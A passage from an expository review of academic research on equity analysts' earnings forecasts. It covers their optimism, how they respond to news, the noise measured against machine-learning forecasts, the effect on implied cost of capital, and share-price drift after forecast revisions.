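Two other datasets show how much the size of the bias depends on the sample. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) covers 1986 to 2019. About a year ahead, the consensus averaged $1.44 per share, while earnings averaged $1.22. The forecasts were therefore optimistic on average, although the paper calls this pessimism. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) covers 2007 to 2025 and measures errors as a percentage of the share price. Both papers also report the average forecast revision over the previous year, which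 can be added to the later forecast's error to get the earlier forecast's error.

| Data | Average excess of the earlier forecast over earnings | Average excess of the later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Guedj and Bouchaud, 1987–2004 | 60% of earnings (one year ahead) | 10% of earnings (one month ahead) |
| Frank and colleagues, 1986–2019 | $0.48 per share (two years ahead) | $0.21 per share (one year ahead) |
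| Banerjee and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 0.70% of the share price (two years ahead) | 0.06% of the share price (one year ahead) |

For a company that earns 5% of its share price, the errors in the last row correspond to forecasts that are 14% too high two years ahead and about 1% too high one year ahead. These forecasts are much less optimistic than those in the older data, but Banerjee and colleagues remove observations far from the median, and these probably include many of the worst disappointments. In the data of Frank and colleagues, the average error a year ahead is −21 cents but the median is only −5 cents, so large disappointments at a minority of companies account for most of the average.

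Perhaps half of the analysts' average overestimate of 21 cents was bad luck, because earnings turned out worse than past data suggested. Frank and colleagues also trained several machine-learning models to forecast the same earnings. A wish to please clients can't bias these models, yet even the least optimistic one was 10 cents too high on average.

### Why analysts might be too optimistic

Analysts may be optimistic because they want to win underwriting work and trading commissions. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, try to distinguish this motive from sincere optimism. Analysts often issue a recommendation and an earnings forecast at the same time. An analyst who truly overrates the company should be too positive in both, but one who wants to generate business has more reason to inflate the recommendation, because small traders follow recommendations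 and not forecasts. Banking pressure may therefore distort recommendations more than it distorts the earnings consensus.

The timing only weakly supports the banking explanation. In 2003, US regulators made the largest investment banks separate their research from their banking business. Guedj and Bouchaud find little optimism from that year on in forecasts made three months ahead. But optimism had also nearly vanished in 1993–95 without any such reform, and it was still significant after 2003 in forecasts made six months ahead.

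Analysts also need managers to talk to them. Managers generally like high forecasts early in the year, to support the share price, and low ones just before the results, so that they can beat them. An analyst who wants access therefore has a reason to start high and finish low. Libby and colleagues found this pattern in 2008 in experiments with working analysts who had a relationship with management to protect. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki found in 2004 that forecasts fell to beatable levels most clearly when the company or its managers went on to sell shares after the announcement. These findings are stronger evidence of this motive than a decline in optimism alone, which would also occur if honest analysts started out too hopeful and learned from the news.

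Managers can also influence forecasts by how they talk. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* tests this by having a language model rewrite managers' remarks in earnings calls without changing the figures. A second model, trained on real calls, then predicts what analysts would forecast and what the company would earn. More upbeat remarks raise the predicted forecast by 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the share price, but raise predicted earnings by only 26. More talk of uncertainty lowers the predicted forecast by 9 basis points and predicted earnings by 41. Both changes make forecasts more optimistic relative to earnings. However, analysts respond too little when managers sound confident, which makes forecasts more pessimistic. All these figures are a model's predictions, since no analyst heard the rewritten calls.

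Career incentives can also bias forecasts. Hong and Kubik found in 2003 that brokerages reward optimistic analysts who promote shares. Analysts may also feel safer near the consensus, because an error that everyone makes is easier to excuse. Guedj and Bouchaud see evidence of such herding in forecast errors that are three to ten times as large as the differences between analysts' forecasts. But an unforeseeable event, such as a factory fire, would make every forecast wrong by a similar amount even if analysts worked independently.

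The consensus can be too high even if every analyst is honest and unbiased. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.20, and the true figure is $2.00. If the most pessimistic analyst stops covering the company rather than publish an unwelcome forecast, the mean rises to $2.05. McNichols and O'Brien reported in 1997 that analysts tend to stop covering companies they view unfavourably and start covering companies they like. A researcher measuring investors' beliefs can't fix this by correcting the published forecasts, because people who still trade the share may hold the missing opinion.

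### Too little or too much response to news

The standard test of how analysts respond to news, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko popularised in 2015, compares forecast errors with forecast revisions. Let $F_0$ be an earlier forecast of a company's earnings for some year, $F_1$ a later forecast for the same year, and $A$ the actual figure. The researcher estimates

$$\underbrace{A - F_1}_{\text{forecast error}} = a + b\,\underbrace{(F_1 - F_0)}_{\text{revision}} + e .$$

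Analysts know their own revision when they publish $F_1$. If they have used their information well, the revision can't help predict the error, and the slope $b$ is zero. A positive slope means analysts underreacted: they revised too little, so earnings tend to come in above the new forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one. A negative slope means they overreacted. The intercept $a$ captures constant optimism. For example, an analyst who responds correctly to information but always forecasts 10 cents too high has $a = -0.10$ and $b = 0$.

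For earnings one year ahead, Banerjee and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.107 when they regress errors in the consensus forecast on revisions to it. After a 10-cent upward revision, earnings beat the new forecast by about a cent more, on average, than they would have without the revision. The effect is statistically clear but small, and revisions explain only about 2% of the variation in errors. One explanation is sticky expectations, meaning analysts are slow to update.

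The same regression on individual forecasts gives a slope of 0.058. The two slopes can differ, and even have opposite signs, because analysts know different things. In the earlier example, nine analysts had a common signal of $2.00 and private signals that averaged $2.20. Their mean forecast rose by 10 cents to $2.10, while the best forecast given all their signals was $2.18. Earnings should then beat the new consensus by 8 cents after a 10-cent revision, a slope of 0.8. The slope for individual forecasts is still zero, because each analyst made the best use of what they knew.

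Now suppose that each analyst gives the private signal a weight of 60% instead of the correct 50%. An analyst whose signal is $2.40 raises the forecast by 24 cents to $2.24, although the best forecast from those two signals is $2.20. The individual slope is $-4/24$, or about −0.17, which means that each analyst overreacts. The consensus rises to $2.12, 6 cents short of $2.18, so its slope is $6/12 = 0.5$, which means that it underreacts.

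Forecasts of economy-wide figures such as inflation often show this pattern. One-year earnings forecasts do not, at least in the data of Banerjee and colleagues, where both slopes are positive. Private information can explain why the consensus slope is larger, but not why individual analysts underreact. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that analysts herd, giving their private information too little weight in order to stay close to the others.

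A second proposed force is wishful thinking. Analysts like to believe that their information is good, so they overrate it unless mistakes would have serious consequences for them. Earnings forecasts are tested quickly and publicly, so herding outweighs wishful thinking and analysts underreact. Forecasts of capital expenditure, a company's spending on things like buildings and equipment, get less scrutiny. The same analysts overreact in these forecasts on the same dates, with slopes of −0.072 for individuals and −0.025 for the consensus.

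The comparison is good evidence against any theory in which analysts simply underreact or overreact to news by nature. It is weaker evidence for wishful thinking, because nobody observes how much a mistake harms an analyst, and the two series may differ in how noisy they are. Experience doesn't consistently reduce bias. Senior analysts underreact less than junior analysts to news about earnings, but overreact more to news about capital expenditure.

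Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, argues that a single slope relating forecast errors to revisions hides opposite mistakes. The paper uses forecasts of company revenues and splits each revision into a response to public news, a response to private news and a correction of earlier errors. When a signal justifies a 1% increase, analysts raise their forecasts by 0.03 percentage points too little if the signal is public and 0.08 too much if it is private. The total revision predicts errors only weakly in new data, but the three parts together predict them well. The response to private news is hard to interpret because Taipliadis infers private signals from how far an analyst departs from an estimated rational consensus, so a random error in a forecast would look like overreaction.

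*Analyst Forecast Revisions and Overconfidence* (Michel and Pandes, 2013) finds that, in data for 1985 to 2012, forecasts far from the previous month's consensus are almost five times less accurate than forecasts close to it. Michel and Pandes attribute this to overconfidence. But analysts make their largest revisions when a company is in upheaval and its earnings are harder for anyone to predict, so overconfidence may not explain the difference.

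The direction of the bias also depends on the forecast horizon. For earnings three or more years ahead, Banerjee and colleagues find slopes of −0.294 for the consensus and −0.110 for individuals, both of which point to overreaction. De Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025) summarize the wider literature similarly in *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, associating underreaction with short-term or consensus forecasts and overreaction with longer-term individual ones. Analysts may extrapolate too much when they forecast far ahead, as research on long-term growth forecasts suggests, but noise can also make the slopes change sign in this way.

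### Noise in the consensus

Suppose an analyst's new forecast contains a random slip $u$ that has nothing to do with the company. The slip raises the revision by $u$ and lowers the forecast error by $u$, which pushes the slope below zero. If the analyst otherwise responds perfectly to news $n$, and the earlier forecast had no slip, the slope is

$$b = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(n) + \mathrm{Var}(u)} .$$

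If the news has a standard deviation of 10 cents and the slips have a standard deviation of 5 cents, the slope is $-25/125 = -0.2$. If the standard deviation of the slips rises to 10 cents, the slope becomes $-0.5$. A researcher would infer that overreaction had grown, even though the analyst's response to real news had not changed.

To find out how large the noise is, de Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, compare the consensus with machine-learning forecasts for US companies from 1990 to 2020. The machines use accounting and price data that were public at the time. Analysts can do better than the machines only if they know something more, and bias and noise count against them:

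$$\text{analysts' squared error} - \text{machine's squared error} = \text{bias} + \text{noise} - \text{information advantage}.$$

To separate the terms, de Silva and Thesmar remove from both the forecasts and the actual earnings whatever the machine can predict from public data. The leftover part of a forecast is private information plus noise, and the leftover part of earnings is private information plus surprise. They share only the private information, so their covariance measures the information advantage. The rest of the leftover variation in forecasts is noise. Bias is the average squared gap between the parts of forecasts and earnings that can be predicted from public data, so it combines optimism with wrong responses to public news.

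The table shows averages over seven machine-learning methods, as a percentage of average squared earnings, with earnings measured relative to the share price.

| Horizon | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Two years | 4.6% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Three years | 5.6% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

Analysts' one-year forecasts are more accurate than every machine forecast because the analysts' extra information outweighs their bias and noise. Their two-year forecasts are less accurate than all the machine forecasts, and less accurate than simply assuming that earnings won't change. Companies with three-year forecasts tend to be larger, older and more profitable, but differences between companies don't fully explain why bias and noise rise with the horizon, since both also rise among companies with forecasts at all three horizons. In later work, de Silva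 and Thesmar found that the information advantage shrinks quickly with the horizon instead of staying flat, but they still found strong increases in bias and noise.

The method assumes that analysts handle their private information correctly. If they overreact to it, the method counts some of the overreaction as noise. De Silva and Thesmar also try a version that allows for overreaction but requires stronger assumptions. In that version, noise still rises, but less steeply.

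The noise in analysts' forecasts increases with the horizon, whereas many standard theories of belief predict that it should fall. In those theories, forecasters know that earnings tend to return to a long-run average, so when they look far ahead they rely on that average and pay little attention to today's misleading signals. De Silva and Thesmar suggest that people instead make a rough guess, anchored on current earnings, when a careful forecast would be inaccurate anyway.

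Averaging over more analysts removes only some of the noise in forecasts. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that moving from one analyst to an unlimited number would cut noise from 1.8% to 0.4% one year ahead, but only from 6.5% to 3.2% three years ahead. About half of the three-year noise is therefore common to all analysts. This shared noise makes forecasts less accurate, but it may be part of what a measure of investor beliefs should capture, because a passing mood that affects all analysts could affect investors as well.

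### Whether the slopes show psychological bias

Frank and colleagues object that a sensible statistician can fail the test of errors and revisions without any psychological bias. When data are scarce or noisy, a forecaster who trusts every pattern in them will mistake chance for information. Statisticians therefore use regularisation, which pulls the weights on the data towards zero. This biases forecasts somewhat, but it can reduce their average squared error because the weights depend less on chance.

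In the paper's model, earnings depend on a company's underlying strength $s$, of which a share $\rho$ carries over from year to year. The forecaster sees only a signal, $s$ plus noise $\eta$, and multiplies it by a weight that gets smaller as the regularisation penalty $\lambda$ rises. If the noise doesn't persist, the slope in the regression of errors on revisions is

$$b = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\lambda - \rho^2\sigma_\eta^2}{(1-\rho^2)\sigma_s^2 + (1+\rho^2)\sigma_\eta^2},$$

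where $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ are the variances of strength and noise. Regularisation makes the forecaster respond too little to real changes, which raises the slope. Noise makes the forecaster respond to changes that aren't real, which lowers it. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\sigma_s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_\eta^2 = 0.25$, the slope is −0.21 without regularisation and +0.26 with $\lambda = 1$.

The forecaster in this model follows a simple rule of thumb and isn't fully rational, because each forecast uses only the current signal. When this year's signal jumps, last year's signal would help show whether the jump is real. A forecaster who knew the model and used all past signals would have a slope of zero. Someone who knew $\rho$ and the variances would also have no reason to regularise, because regularising helps when the weights must be estimated from limited data, and the formula leaves out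 that estimation.

The experiments with real machine-learning models are more convincing, because these models do have to learn from limited data. Frank and colleagues vary the strength of regularisation in gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The one-year slope falls from 0.675 with the strongest regularisation to −0.040 with the weakest. The most accurate version has a slope of 0.058, while a version with a slope statistically indistinguishable from zero has a squared error about 2% larger. So the most accurate forecaster can fail the test, and a slope other than zero doesn't prove a psychological bias.

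That does not yet show that analysts are unbiased. One year ahead, the analysts' slope is 0.114, while those of the main machine-learning models range from 0.006 to 0.058, so the models' forecasts underreact at most about half as much as the analysts' do. Two years ahead, the models' forecasts overreact strongly, with slopes between −0.23 and −0.61, but the analysts' slope is −0.003. The model with the slope of −0.61 also has about twice the analysts' squared error, which makes it a poor example of good statistical practice.

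Frank and colleagues also compare analysts with and without technical degrees before and after 2013, when machine-learning software became easy to use. The slope fell by 0.167 for technical analysts, from 0.020 to −0.147, and by 0.121 for the others, from 0.107 to −0.014. They conclude that technical analysts adopted the new methods and changed more, but the difference of 0.046 between the two falls is less than half its standard error if the four estimates are independent. Nobody knows which analysts used the software. Stronger regularisation should also raise the slope, so the fall fits the theory only if analysts had previously regularised even more heavily by instinct.

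If a forecast revision predicts the forecast error, a researcher can correct the forecast without knowing whether the analyst was timid or just cautious with noisy data. Some researchers now measure bias directly as the gap between the consensus and a machine-learning forecast. The cause of the bias matters more to someone who wants to infer from analysts' mistakes how investors think.

### Optimism in the implied cost of capital

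Forecast errors also affect estimates of the return that investors require. Researchers often estimate it as the implied cost of capital, the rate $r$ at which the payments that analysts' earnings forecasts imply are worth exactly today's share price $P$:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Here $D_t$ is the payment to shareholders in year $t$, which the researcher derives from forecast earnings and an assumption about how much the company pays out. If payments grow at a constant rate $g$, the formula reduces to

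$$r = \frac{D_1}{P} + g .$$

The method is appealing because it doesn't need decades of past returns. But it takes the share price as given, so optimistic forecasts raise the implied return $r$. Suppose a share costs $100, and analysts expect earnings of $6 next year, half of which the company will pay out, with growth of 5% a year. The implied return is $3 + 5 = 8\%$. If unbiased forecasts would be earnings of $5.60 and growth of 4%, the implied return should be $2.8 + 4 = 6.8\%$. With a safe return of 4%, optimism raises the apparent risk premium from 2.8% to 4%. The growth forecast accounts for 1 of the 1.2 percentage points of bias, because an error in the growth rate changes $r$ by the same amount.

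The 8% measures investors' beliefs only if they share the analysts' optimism. In that case, they expect to earn 8% but will earn less. If they instead correct for the optimism, they expect 6.8%, and the 8% overstates both what they expect and what they will earn.

Easton and Sommers (2007), in *Effect of Analysts' Optimism on Estimates of the Expected Rate of Return*, estimate how much optimism raises implied returns by comparing those based on analysts' forecasts with those based on the earnings companies actually reported. The forecast-based returns are 2.84 percentage points higher. Several earlier studies had put the risk premium on shares at around 3%, so correcting for optimism would remove nearly all of it.

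That estimate gives small companies as much weight as large ones. When Easton and Sommers weight companies by market value, the bias falls to 1.60 points and the corrected premium is 4.43%. The bias also depends on the valuation formula. With a newer model by Ashton and Wang (2010), it is 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the corrected premium is about 3.6%. Easton and Sommers also find that optimism varies with company size and with analysts' recommendations, so a researcher who compares the implied returns of two groups of companies may mistake a difference in optimism for a difference in the return investors require.

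## What changes in the consensus say about later returns

A constant bias matters less when researchers look at changes in forecasts. If an analyst's forecasts are always 10 cents too high, subtracting the old forecast from the new one removes the bias and leaves mostly the analyst's response to news. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that shares tend to outperform for some months after analysts raise their forecasts and to lag after analysts cut them, a pattern they call post-revision drift.

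The drift is evidence that the consensus predicts returns. What it implies about investors' beliefs depends on whether investors or analysts are slow to react to news.

### Three measures of revision

Suppose ten analysts cover a company. The table shows their mean month-end forecasts of its earnings per share for one fiscal year. The share price is $80 until the end of month 5.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
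|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.04 | $4.04 | $4.08 | $4.12 | $4.20 |

In month 6, four analysts raise their forecasts by 25 cents each, one cuts by 20 cents and five do nothing. With $c_t$ for the consensus and $P_t$ for the share price at the end of month $t$, the monthly revision is

$$\frac{c_t - c_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}} = \frac{4.20 - 4.12}{80} = 0.10\% .$$

The six-month cumulative revision adds up six of these:

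$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{c_{t-k} - c_{t-k-1}}{P_{t-k-1}} = \frac{0.20}{80} = 0.25\% .$$

The balance of changes is the number of analysts who raised their forecasts minus the number who cut them, divided by the total number of analysts. If four of ten analysts raised their forecasts and one cut, the balance is $(4-1)/10 = 30\%$.

A single analyst can dominate the monthly revision. If one analyst had raised a forecast by 80 cents and nobody else had moved, the monthly revision would still be 0.10%, but the balance would be only 10%. The balance's weakness is that it ignores the size of each change, so a one-cent increase counts as much as a one-dollar increase.

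The six-month measure accounts for analysts revising at different times. Givoly and Lakonishok (1979), in *The Information Content of Financial Analysts' Forecasts of Earnings*, found that monthly changes in the average forecast tended to keep the same sign for over 90% of the companies they studied, because some analysts revised first and others followed.

Dividing the revision by the share price avoids misleadingly large percentages when earnings are close to zero. A forecast that rises from 1 cent to 2 cents has doubled, though little has changed. But the share price also affects the ranking. The 8-cent increase is 1.9% of the old forecast whatever the share price, while it is 0.10% of an $80 share price and 0.20% of a $40 one. Shares that are cheap relative to earnings therefore get more extreme scores, both positive and negative.

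Analysts' early optimism fades during the year, so the average forecast revision is negative and a revision of zero is better than average. In *The efficiency of earnings forecast pricing* (Hsu and Jin, 2014), the mean revision across 930,474 individual forecasts was −0.23% of the share price, although the median was only −0.02%. Researchers therefore often rank companies against each other instead of buying every share with a positive revision.

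### Returns before and after a revision

Givoly and Lakonishok followed 49 US companies in chemicals, oil refining and transport equipment from 1967 to 1974. For each company, they tracked the analyst who had revised forecasts most often the year before. They chose this over the consensus because the consensus can change when an analyst joins or leaves, and because it moves only gradually after the first analyst reacts.

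They then calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that its usual relation to the market does not explain, and compared them with the average for all 49 companies. The table shows the results for 584 revisions of more than 5%.

| Average abnormal return | Month before | Month of revision | First month after | Second month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward revisions | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
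| Downward revisions | −1.6% | −1.2% | −0.4% | −0.6% |

Prices were already moving in the month before the revision. For upward revisions, 2.7 of the 4.7 percentage points came in the two months after the revision, when the new forecast was already public. For downward revisions, only 1.0 of the 3.8 points came in those months, so prices seem to have absorbed bad news faster. The drift after upward revisions was positive in all eight years, but the sample was small and covered only three industries.

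Later researchers used the consensus itself. Hsu and Jin describe a 1984 study by Hawkins and colleagues, who repeatedly formed portfolios of the 20 shares with the largest monthly increase in the I/B/E/S mean forecast. Between 1975 and 1980, these portfolios earned an abnormal return of 14.2% over the following year. Hsu and Jin also describe Stickel's 1991 finding that prices drift for about six months after the consensus is revised. After three months, shares with the most positive revisions had gained about 5%, and those with the most negative had lost about 3%.

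Chan, Jegadeesh and Lakonishok (1996), in *Momentum Strategies*, tested the idea on a much larger set of companies. According to Peake's (1997) digest of the paper, the sample covered shares listed on the New York and American exchanges and Nasdaq between 1977 and 1993. They found that revisions helped predict returns over the next six months and the next year, even among large companies only. In a later article, *The Profitability of Momentum Strategies* (1999), they report that between 1973 and 1993, shares with the highest average of past consensus revisions outperformed those with the lowest by 9.7 percentage points over the following year.

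Some revisions contain more news than others. Suppose the consensus is $2.20. An analyst who raises a forecast from $2.00 to $2.10 may only be catching up with the others, but a move to $2.30 passes the consensus and is more likely to reflect new information. In *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Market Price Discovery*, Gleason and Lee (2003) make this distinction and find that much of the delayed price change after a revision comes around the company's later earnings announcements and forecast revisions. They also find that prices adjust less efficiently when few analysts cover a company.

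Hsu and Jin repeated the test for the same years. Between 1994 and 1998, shares returned 5.7 percentage points more over six months when their analysts had moved above both their own previous forecast and the consensus than when their analysts had moved below both. But a revision is a weak predictor of any single share's return. In their full sample, which runs to 2008, the correlation between the direction of the revision and the return was 0.25 for the three days around the revision and only 0.02 for the following year.

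### A model of sticky expectations

One explanation for the drift is that people hold on to part of their old forecast when news arrives. Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018) build a model on this idea in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*. Let $F_0$ be the old forecast, $E_1$ the best forecast after the news, and $s$ the share of the old forecast that people keep. The new forecast is

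$$F_1 = (1-s)E_1 + sF_0 .$$

The revision is then $F_1 - F_0 = (1-s)(E_1 - F_0)$, and the expected forecast error is $E_1 - F_1 = s(E_1 - F_0)$. Dividing the error by the revision gives

$$b = \frac{s}{1-s},$$

which is the slope in the regression of forecast errors on revisions. If the old forecast was $2.00 and the news justifies $2.20, someone with $s = 0.14$ moves to about $2.17. The revision is 17.2 cents and the expected error is 2.8 cents, so the slope is about 0.16.

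That is close to what Bouchaud and colleagues estimate. They calculate their own consensus for US companies from 1989 to 2015, using only forecasts made in the 45 days after an annual earnings announcement. Their slope is 0.165, which implies a stickiness of 0.14 over a year. If 14% of a forecast remains after four quarterly updates, each update keeps about 60% of the previous forecast. The slope of 0.107 that Banerjee and colleagues found in more recent data implies a yearly stickiness of about 10%.

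The model also predicts that each revision will partly repeat the one before, since people absorb the same news in stages. Regressing revisions on earlier revisions should therefore give a slope of $s$. Bouchaud and colleagues get 0.06, a noisier estimate from about a third as many observations, because few analysts forecast three years ahead. When they estimate stickiness separately for 6,938 analysts, the average is 0.16, but more than a quarter of the analysts have negative values, meaning they overreact.

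To connect forecasts to prices, Bouchaud and colleagues assume that all investors are equally sticky and want no reward for risk. Suppose a company pays out all its profits, the interest rate is zero, and investors learn that the company will earn an extra $2 a share next year, with 80% of the extra profit persisting from each year to the next. The news is worth $2/(1-0.8) = 10$ dollars a share, but investors with a stickiness of 14% raise the price by only $8.60.

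Over the next year, a shareholder receives the extra $2, while the increase in the share price shrinks from $8.60 to $7.84 as part of the extra profit fades. The shareholder gains $7.84 + 2 - 8.60 = 1.24$ dollars on average. With correct beliefs, the increase would have been $10 at first and $8 a year later, and the average gain would have been zero.

In this model, high profits predict high returns if profits persist, because investors have not yet fully reacted to the good news. Between 1990 and 2015, buying companies with high operating cash flow relative to their assets and selling those with low cash flow earned an alpha of 70 basis points a month. When Bouchaud and colleagues sorted companies into thirds by the stickiness of their analysts' forecasts, the alpha was 102 basis points a month in the stickiest third and 51 in the least sticky. It was also 27 basis points higher for companies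 with the most persistent cash flows than for those with the least persistent.

These comparisons connect analysts' mistakes to share prices, which a forecast regression alone cannot do. If analysts' beliefs were unrelated to investors' beliefs, forecast stickiness should not matter for returns. But a third factor could affect both stickiness and returns. Bouchaud and colleagues find that analysts' forecasts are stickier for companies with volatile earnings, and investors may find the same companies hard to value even if they never read a forecast.

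The measure of stickiness also uses forecasts from the whole period, which introduces look-ahead bias. Each company has only about nine usable years, so Bouchaud and colleagues could not use past data alone. They simulated 10,000 markets with fully rational investors to see whether the bias could create their main result, and found that it tended to produce the opposite pattern. This supports the finding, but an investor in 1995 could not have known which companies would turn out to have sticky analysts.

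The size of the effect is harder to explain. In the example, someone who waits a year, until the company reports the first extra $2, gains only about 14 cents over the following year, because investors have already absorbed nearly all the original news. On a $100 share that is 0.14%, while the real strategy has an alpha of more than 8% a year. The model works better if people update every quarter and keep 60% of their old forecast each time, because their forecasts would still be missing 36% of the news one quarter after it arrived.

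The model also doesn't fit companies whose analysts overreact. It predicts that their share prices will reverse after a rise or fall, but buying past winners and selling past losers still earned 111 basis points a month in the least sticky third of companies, where the typical estimate of $s$ is −0.23. Many of the negative estimates may be wrong, because there are so few years of data per company. If they are right, something besides sticky forecasts must contribute to these returns.

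### Slow investors or slow analysts

In the sticky-expectations model, investors share analysts' beliefs, and both update slowly. But the drift could also arise because investors are slow to follow analysts. If the news justifies a forecast of $2.20 and the consensus reaches $2.17, the consensus measures investors' beliefs correctly only if they also believe $2.17. They may still believe $2.05, in which case the consensus overstates how much they have learned, and the price will drift even if analysts make no mistake.

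*Analyst underreaction and the post‐forecast revision drift* (Chen, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues, 2020) examines the analysts' role in the drift in returns after forecast revisions, which it says most earlier research blamed on investors. Some evidence does point to analysts. Chan and colleagues (1999) found that when shares had poor past returns, analysts kept cutting their forecasts for up to a year. They also found that when earnings news surprised the market, the next two announcements tended to surprise it in the same direction. Both findings make sense if investors and analysts share the same outdated view.

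Investors seem to react more slowly than analysts when a company's earnings news and analysts' forecast revisions conflict. Huang (2022), in *The Value of Analyst Forecast Revisions*, studies forecasts made within two days of US companies' quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to 2019. Later returns were highest when a company's earnings were among the most disappointing but analysts had raised their annual forecasts the most. Analysts had apparently seen something encouraging behind the bad result that investors had not yet priced in.

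### Whether the drift is a reward for risk

Some evidence suggests that higher risk does not explain the higher returns on shares with upward revisions. *Momentum Strategies* reports that market risk, company size and the book-to-market ratio do not explain the drift after earnings news. In Givoly and Lakonishok's data, shares with upward and downward revisions were almost equally sensitive to the market.

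The timing of the returns is stronger evidence against risk as the explanation. Gleason and Lee, and Hsu and Jin, find that much of the delayed return comes when companies report earnings or analysts revise again. If investors had misjudged the earnings, prices should correct when the earnings are reported. Investors may also want a premium for holding shares through an uncertain announcement, but that should raise returns after both upward and downward revisions, so it would not explain why shares with downward revisions fell in the 1990s.

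Analysts' expectations can also help test whether profitable companies earn higher returns because they are riskier. If they do, people who understand the risk should expect higher returns from them. Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues (2016), in *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks*, calculate the returns implied by analysts' target prices for 2003 to 2012. The return analysts expected was 1.2 percentage points lower for the most profitable company than for the least profitable, but the actual return was 5 points higher. The higher returns apparently surprised the analysts, but some investors may have expected them.

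### Overlap with price momentum

Price momentum is the tendency of shares that have done well over the past several months to keep outperforming. Momentum could explain post-revision drift, because analysts tend to raise forecasts for shares that have already risen. In the 1999 article by Chan and colleagues, ranking shares by their past six-month returns produced a return spread of 15.4 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.7 for ranking them by revisions.

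But revisions and past returns each contained information about later returns that the other lacked, and strategies that combined them earned more than strategies that used either alone. Peake notes that the effect of earnings surprises fades sooner than that of past returns, possibly because uncertainty about near-term earnings resolves sooner than the wider uncertainty that affects share prices.

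More recent data show a similar pattern. Gupta and Kulkarni (2025) of MSCI, which designs share indexes, study a measure they call *Analyst Sentiment*. It gives equal weight to changes in analysts' forecasts of sales, earnings and cash flow, their target prices and their recommendations. Across a worldwide set of shares from 1994 to 2025, its average correlation with momentum was just above 0.3. Within each of five groups sorted by momentum, shares with the most favourable changes beat those with the least favourable.

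### Whether analysts only repeat public news

Analysts often issue revisions just after a company announcement. Altınkılıç and Hansen argued in 2009 that revisions mostly repeat what investors already know. According to Huang, their work and a 2013 follow-up found large price moves before revisions and only trivial ones immediately afterwards.

A share price can drift after a forecast revision even if it barely reacts to the revision itself. Suppose a company announces good news on Monday, its share price rises by 4%, and an analyst raises a forecast on Tuesday. The price may barely react on Tuesday because the forecast contains no new information. If Monday's rise was too small, the price will still drift up over the following months, and the revision will predict the drift because it reflects the same news.

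Huang objects that Altınkılıç and Hansen did not observe the news that analysts were supposedly repeating. Some prices may have moved early because analysts told favoured clients about their revisions before publishing them. Huang can control for the earnings surprise by studying revisions made just after earnings announcements. Companies with the highest average revisions outperformed those with the lowest by 3.4% over 90 days. Ranking companies by earnings surprise instead gave a difference of 1.8% to 2.2%.

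When Huang puts revisions and earnings surprises in the same regression, revisions make the surprise relative to analysts' forecasts redundant, but not the surprise relative to a statistical model of past earnings. Analysts therefore miss some of what extremely good results imply. The drift comes mainly from announcements where managers gave no guidance about future earnings, which suggests analysts are not just copying managers' forecasts.

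An earnings announcement contains much more than an earnings figure. Analysts may raise their forecasts because of strong orders or a manager's answer to a question, and anyone listening could have drawn the same conclusion. In Huang's interpretation, investors underreact to a broad set of information in the announcement, and revisions capture that information better than the headline surprise does. Revisions can therefore help a researcher predict returns even if analysts have no private information.

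Givoly and Lakonishok had earlier excluded revisions made in months with quarterly earnings announcements. The two-month drift after upward revisions rose from 2.7% to 3.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earnings announcements therefore cannot explain all of the drift, but analysts may also have been responding to other public news, such as a change in the oil price.

### Trading costs and later data

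Trading costs reduce the profit from acting on these predictions. Givoly and Lakonishok assumed that each purchase or sale costs 1%. An investor who buys a share after an upward revision of more than 5% and sells it two months later keeps 0.7% after costs, out of a drift of 2.7%. A long-short portfolio earns 3.7% before costs, but its four trades cost at least 4%. Only the largest revisions, above 10%, gave a long-short return clearly above the costs, at 6.1%.

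Hsu and Jin found that the drift was much weaker after the years Gleason and Lee studied. The table shows returns over the six months after a revision, relative to companies of similar size.

| | 1994–98 | 1999–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| After favourable revisions | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| After unfavourable revisions | −3.5% | 0.6% |
| Difference | 5.7 points | 0.9 points |

Most of the decline came about because shares stopped falling after unfavourable revisions. When Hsu and Jin formed monthly portfolios, which handle overlapping returns better, they found a drift only after favourable revisions and only among shares priced below $10. A portfolio of these cheap shares earned an abnormal return of about 8% over six months, but buying and selling it cost about 6%. They conclude that chance and trading costs can explain the drift.

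However, their results do not show a steady decline. They use a regression to estimate the effect for companies with many analysts and forecasts by analysts without star rankings, controlling for the size of the revision and several features of the company. The estimated difference in one-year returns between favourable and unfavourable revisions was about 3 percentage points in 1993–98 and 4 points from late 2002 to 2008, but it was negative in between, during the internet bubble and its collapse. Chance also does not explain well why delayed returns arrive so often with later earnings news.

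The results for 1994–98 were still strong 15 years or more after Givoly and Lakonishok's article, so publication alone did not end the drift either. In 1999, Chan and colleagues also reported that their main results held for 1994–98, but they warned that the strategies require frequent trading, often in small companies whose shares are expensive to trade.

Gupta and Kulkarni examine how MSCI's measure performed from February 2022 to June 2025. They treat this period as a new test because MSCI's 2023 description of the measure used data that ended in January 2022. The measure earned 2.5% a year after they removed the effects of other known patterns, such as value and momentum. Only momentum earned more, and no other pattern in MSCI's model had a better return for its risk.

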